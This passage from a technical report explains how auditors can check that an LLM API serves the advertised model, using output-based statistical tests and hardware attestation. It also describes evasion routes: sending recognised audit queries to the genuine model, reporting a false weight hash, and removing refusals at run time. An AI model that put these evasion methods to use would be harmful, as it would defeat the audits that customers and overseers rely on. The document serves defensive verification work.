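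Cai and colleagues consider token probabilities the strongest evidence available from software alone, because they respond to small changes in the weights, including quantisation. But the probabilities also varied between two kinds of graphics processor and between versions of the serving software. Few companies reveal them in full, and a company that recognised an audit could return the genuine model's probabilities.

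### Newer tests

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for mixtures that needs only the service's replies and a local copy of the advertised model. It looks for individual replies that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. The auditor calculates how improbable each reply is according to the local copy and converts this into a score:

z = (surprise of the reply − expected surprise) / standard deviation

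A reply with a surprise of 51 scores 3.5 if the model's own replies average 30 with a standard deviation of 6. An honest company may use an unusual temperature or other settings, which tend to shift all the scores together. To correct for this, the auditor first finds the temperature at which the scores add up to roughly zero, then counts the replies that still score above 3. The service fails if the count exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set by running the model themselves under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. In the main tests, the threshold was between 5 and 8 out of 200 replies.

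Among 26 ordinary services that appeared to be honest, the one the test wrongly flagged most often was flagged in 6.9% of audits. The table shows how often the test caught a company that secretly answered 10% of requests with a substitute for Qwen3.8-27B. Short replies had at most 30 tokens and long ones at most 400.

| Substitute | Short, 200 requests | Short, 400 requests | Long, 200 requests | Long, 400 requests |
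|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 33% | 62% | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 71% | 0% | 0% |

The test almost never detected the developer's version of Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the advertised model, in long replies. Even when that model wrote a quarter of those replies, the detection rate was at most 7%. This suggests the test may also struggle to detect weight edits, because a lightly edited copy is usually closer to the original than the previous release is.

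Quantised services that stored weights in about four bits passed nearly every audit of short replies, even though rounding to four bits changes most of the weights. Mei and colleagues count some quantised versions as legitimate configurations, so they designed the test to accept them. With long replies, the test never flagged the four-bit Qwen services but flagged the four-bit Gemma services in 2 to 53% of audits.

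*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes what may be the most relevant test for edited weights. The auditor ranks each reply from the service among replies from an authentic local copy of the model. If the service is honest, the ranks should spread evenly. Zhu and colleagues tried the test on harmful fine-tuning, quantisation, jailbreak prompts and complete substitution, and report that it had more power than earlier tests. But when Mei and colleagues adapted it to allow for the same range of honest settings as their own test, it caught none of the 10% mixtures in short replies with 200 requests. They were testing a competitor's method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

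### Fingerprints from simple questions

Both of those tests need the advertised model's weights, which outsiders don't have for closed models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed for relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. It needs only a trusted service to compare with, such as the developer's own.

The auditor asks five simple questions 50 times each, for example asking the model to pick a number, a letter or a colour. Models differ in which answers they give most often. Suppose the trusted service returned "7" in 600 of 1,000 replies and the relay returned it in 20 of 50. A chi-squared test compares these counts with the ones expected if both services behaved the same. It gives a p-value of about 0.005, which means that two services that behaved the same would differ at least this much in about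 one in 200 audits. The auditor then combines the p-values for all five questions. If the other four were 0.5, the combined value would be about 0.025, low enough to flag the relay at the usual 5% limit.

Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another. Even for the hardest pair to distinguish, the average p-value was about 0.005. For the four advertised models they examined most closely, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct. That figure averages over 15 substitutes and only one honest service, so a test that flagged everything would still score 94%, but a score above 99.5% implies a false positive rate below 8%.

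Each audit of these four cost between $0.003 and $0.048, after a one-time cost of up to $0.96 to collect the reference answers. But a relay could easily notice someone asking the same five questions 50 times and send those requests to the genuine model, a risk Miao and colleagues acknowledge. Their method can also estimate what share of requests goes to a substitute, but only among the auditor's own requests, which the relay may treat differently from ordinary traffic.

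An auditor can't use the developer's own service as a reference if the developer is suspected of changing the model. The auditor could instead record the model's answers to a set of questions when it is approved, then ask the same questions later. Comparing the answers would show whether the behaviour had changed, though an innocent change of settings could also cause a mismatch.

### Why random queries miss rare changes

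All these tests depend on the change affecting some of the prompts the auditor sends. Suppose an edit alters the reply to one prompt in a million, and the auditor sends 10,000 random prompts. The chance that at least one of them reveals the edit is

1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00995

or about 1%.

| Share of prompts affected | Chance of a hit in 200 queries | Chance of a hit in 10,000 queries | Queries for a 95% chance |
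|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 87% | Nearly 100% | About 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 63% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 1% | About 3 million |

An auditor could afford three million queries, which would cost about $100 to $2,300 at the prices Mei and colleagues paid. Scoring the replies would take 500 to 2,000 hours on a graphics processor. But the auditor would have to find about three altered replies among three million. If the scores of unaltered replies followed a normal distribution, about 4,000 of them would be above 3 by chance. In an audit of 200 requests, one altered reply would add at most one to the count, which would rarely be enough to cross the threshold.

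One in a million is also a high estimate of how often ordinary prompts would trigger a deliberate backdoor. If the trigger is a random string of ten letters, there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ possibilities, so ordinary prompts will practically never contain the right one.

These odds apply only to an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. An auditor who suspects that a model gives the wrong capital for Malaysia can just ask it.

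### How hardware can identify the running model

To catch a rare change, the auditor needs evidence about the weights themselves. Some processors can provide it through a trusted execution environment, which is an isolated part of the machine. The processor encrypts this environment's memory so that even the machine's operator can't read or alter it. The processor can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of what software is running. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) defines remote attestation as signed evidence that ties a computation's output to its program code.

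For a language model, the process works roughly like this:

1. The company starts a confidential virtual machine, a protected computer within the computer. The processor hashes the software that the machine starts with, and a log records the hashes of programs it loads later.
2. The graphics processor produces its own signed report. As *EnclaveX* (2026) explains for Nvidia's Hopper chips, this lets the auditor confirm that the chip is genuine and is running in confidential mode.
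3. The serving software loads the weights, hashes them and adds the hash to the evidence.
4. The main processor signs the evidence with a key that the auditor can trace back to the manufacturer, such as Intel or AMD.
5. The auditor checks the signatures, compares the software hashes with those of the published code, and compares the weight hash with the approved checkpoint's signed reference hash.

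In step 3, the hardware identifies the weights only indirectly. *Attestable Audit* (2026) explains that the auditor trusts the weight hash because the hardware has identified the program that calculated it, and the auditor can read that program's source code. A program written to deceive the auditor could load one file and report the hash of another.

If the hashes match, the auditor knows that the server loaded the approved file, without even the kind of edits that no prompt would reveal. *Attestable Audit* proposes running safety tests on the weights inside another protected machine and issuing a certificate that links the results to the hash. A customer could then check that the running model is the one that was tested, while the weights stay secret.

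The company could still attest one machine and send users to another. To prevent this, the evidence should include the key for the user's encrypted connection, so that only the attested machine can read the request. It should also include a fresh random number from whoever is checking, or the company could reuse an old attestation.

### How much attestation slows a model down

Cai and colleagues measured how much a protected environment slowed Llama 3 8B on one H100 graphics processor. With 64 simultaneous requests, the server produced 2.9% fewer tokens per second, but the first token of each reply took 16% longer to arrive. With one request at a time, output fell by 15%. The 2.9% figure matters most to a busy service that charges by the token.

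Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found similar slowdowns on newer B200 chips. Well-configured servers lost about 1 to 3% of their speed, while standard software could lose 30 to 40% because of avoidable settings. Training on eight chips slowed by about 10 to 13%. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field. They did not measure how long attestation takes or test whether the protection withstands an attack.

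A slowdown of a few percent is probably not the main obstacle for large services. Companies also need suitable hardware, must publish enough of their serving software for others to check, and must want to offer attestation.

### What the auditor still has to trust

With attestation, the auditor relies less on the company's honesty and more on the chip manufacturer's. If the manufacturer certified a false key, or someone extracted a real one from a chip, a computer with no protection could produce attestations that look genuine.

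The auditor also has to trust the serving software or read its code. A matching weight hash shows which file the software loaded, but many servers can round the weights after loading them or apply a separate low-rank adapter while the model runs. Both change the numbers used in the calculation without changing the file on disk. The evidence therefore needs to cover the server's settings and any adapter files as well as the main checkpoint.

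### Changing behaviour without changing the weights

A company can also change what a model does without editing its weights. It can add hidden instructions to each prompt, filter the replies, or alter the activations as the model runs.

Refusal removal shows how close the two can be. The weight edit described earlier replaces W with W − r rᵀW, where r is the refusal direction. For any input x, the edited matrix produces

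W′x = Wx − r(rᵀWx)

A server can remove the model's refusals in the same way while keeping the original weights, by calculating Wx and then subtracting r(rᵀWx). The weight hash still matches. An auditor could find the extra step by reading the server's code, if the attestation covers that code. Hidden instructions are easier to overlook because a server may load them as ordinary data, so the auditor should also ask for a hash of the system prompt. The attestation does not cover filters that run on another machine.

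Output tests can detect changes in how a model is served, but they don't reveal the cause. In 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones, Mei and colleagues' test flagged a service that openly adds its own system prompt. Miao and colleagues say their test can't distinguish a substituted model from hidden instructions, document retrieval or added tools. Attestation can help narrow down the cause. If an output test repeatedly flags a service whose attested weights match the approved checkpoint, the auditor should look at how the company serves the model before suspecting another weight edit.
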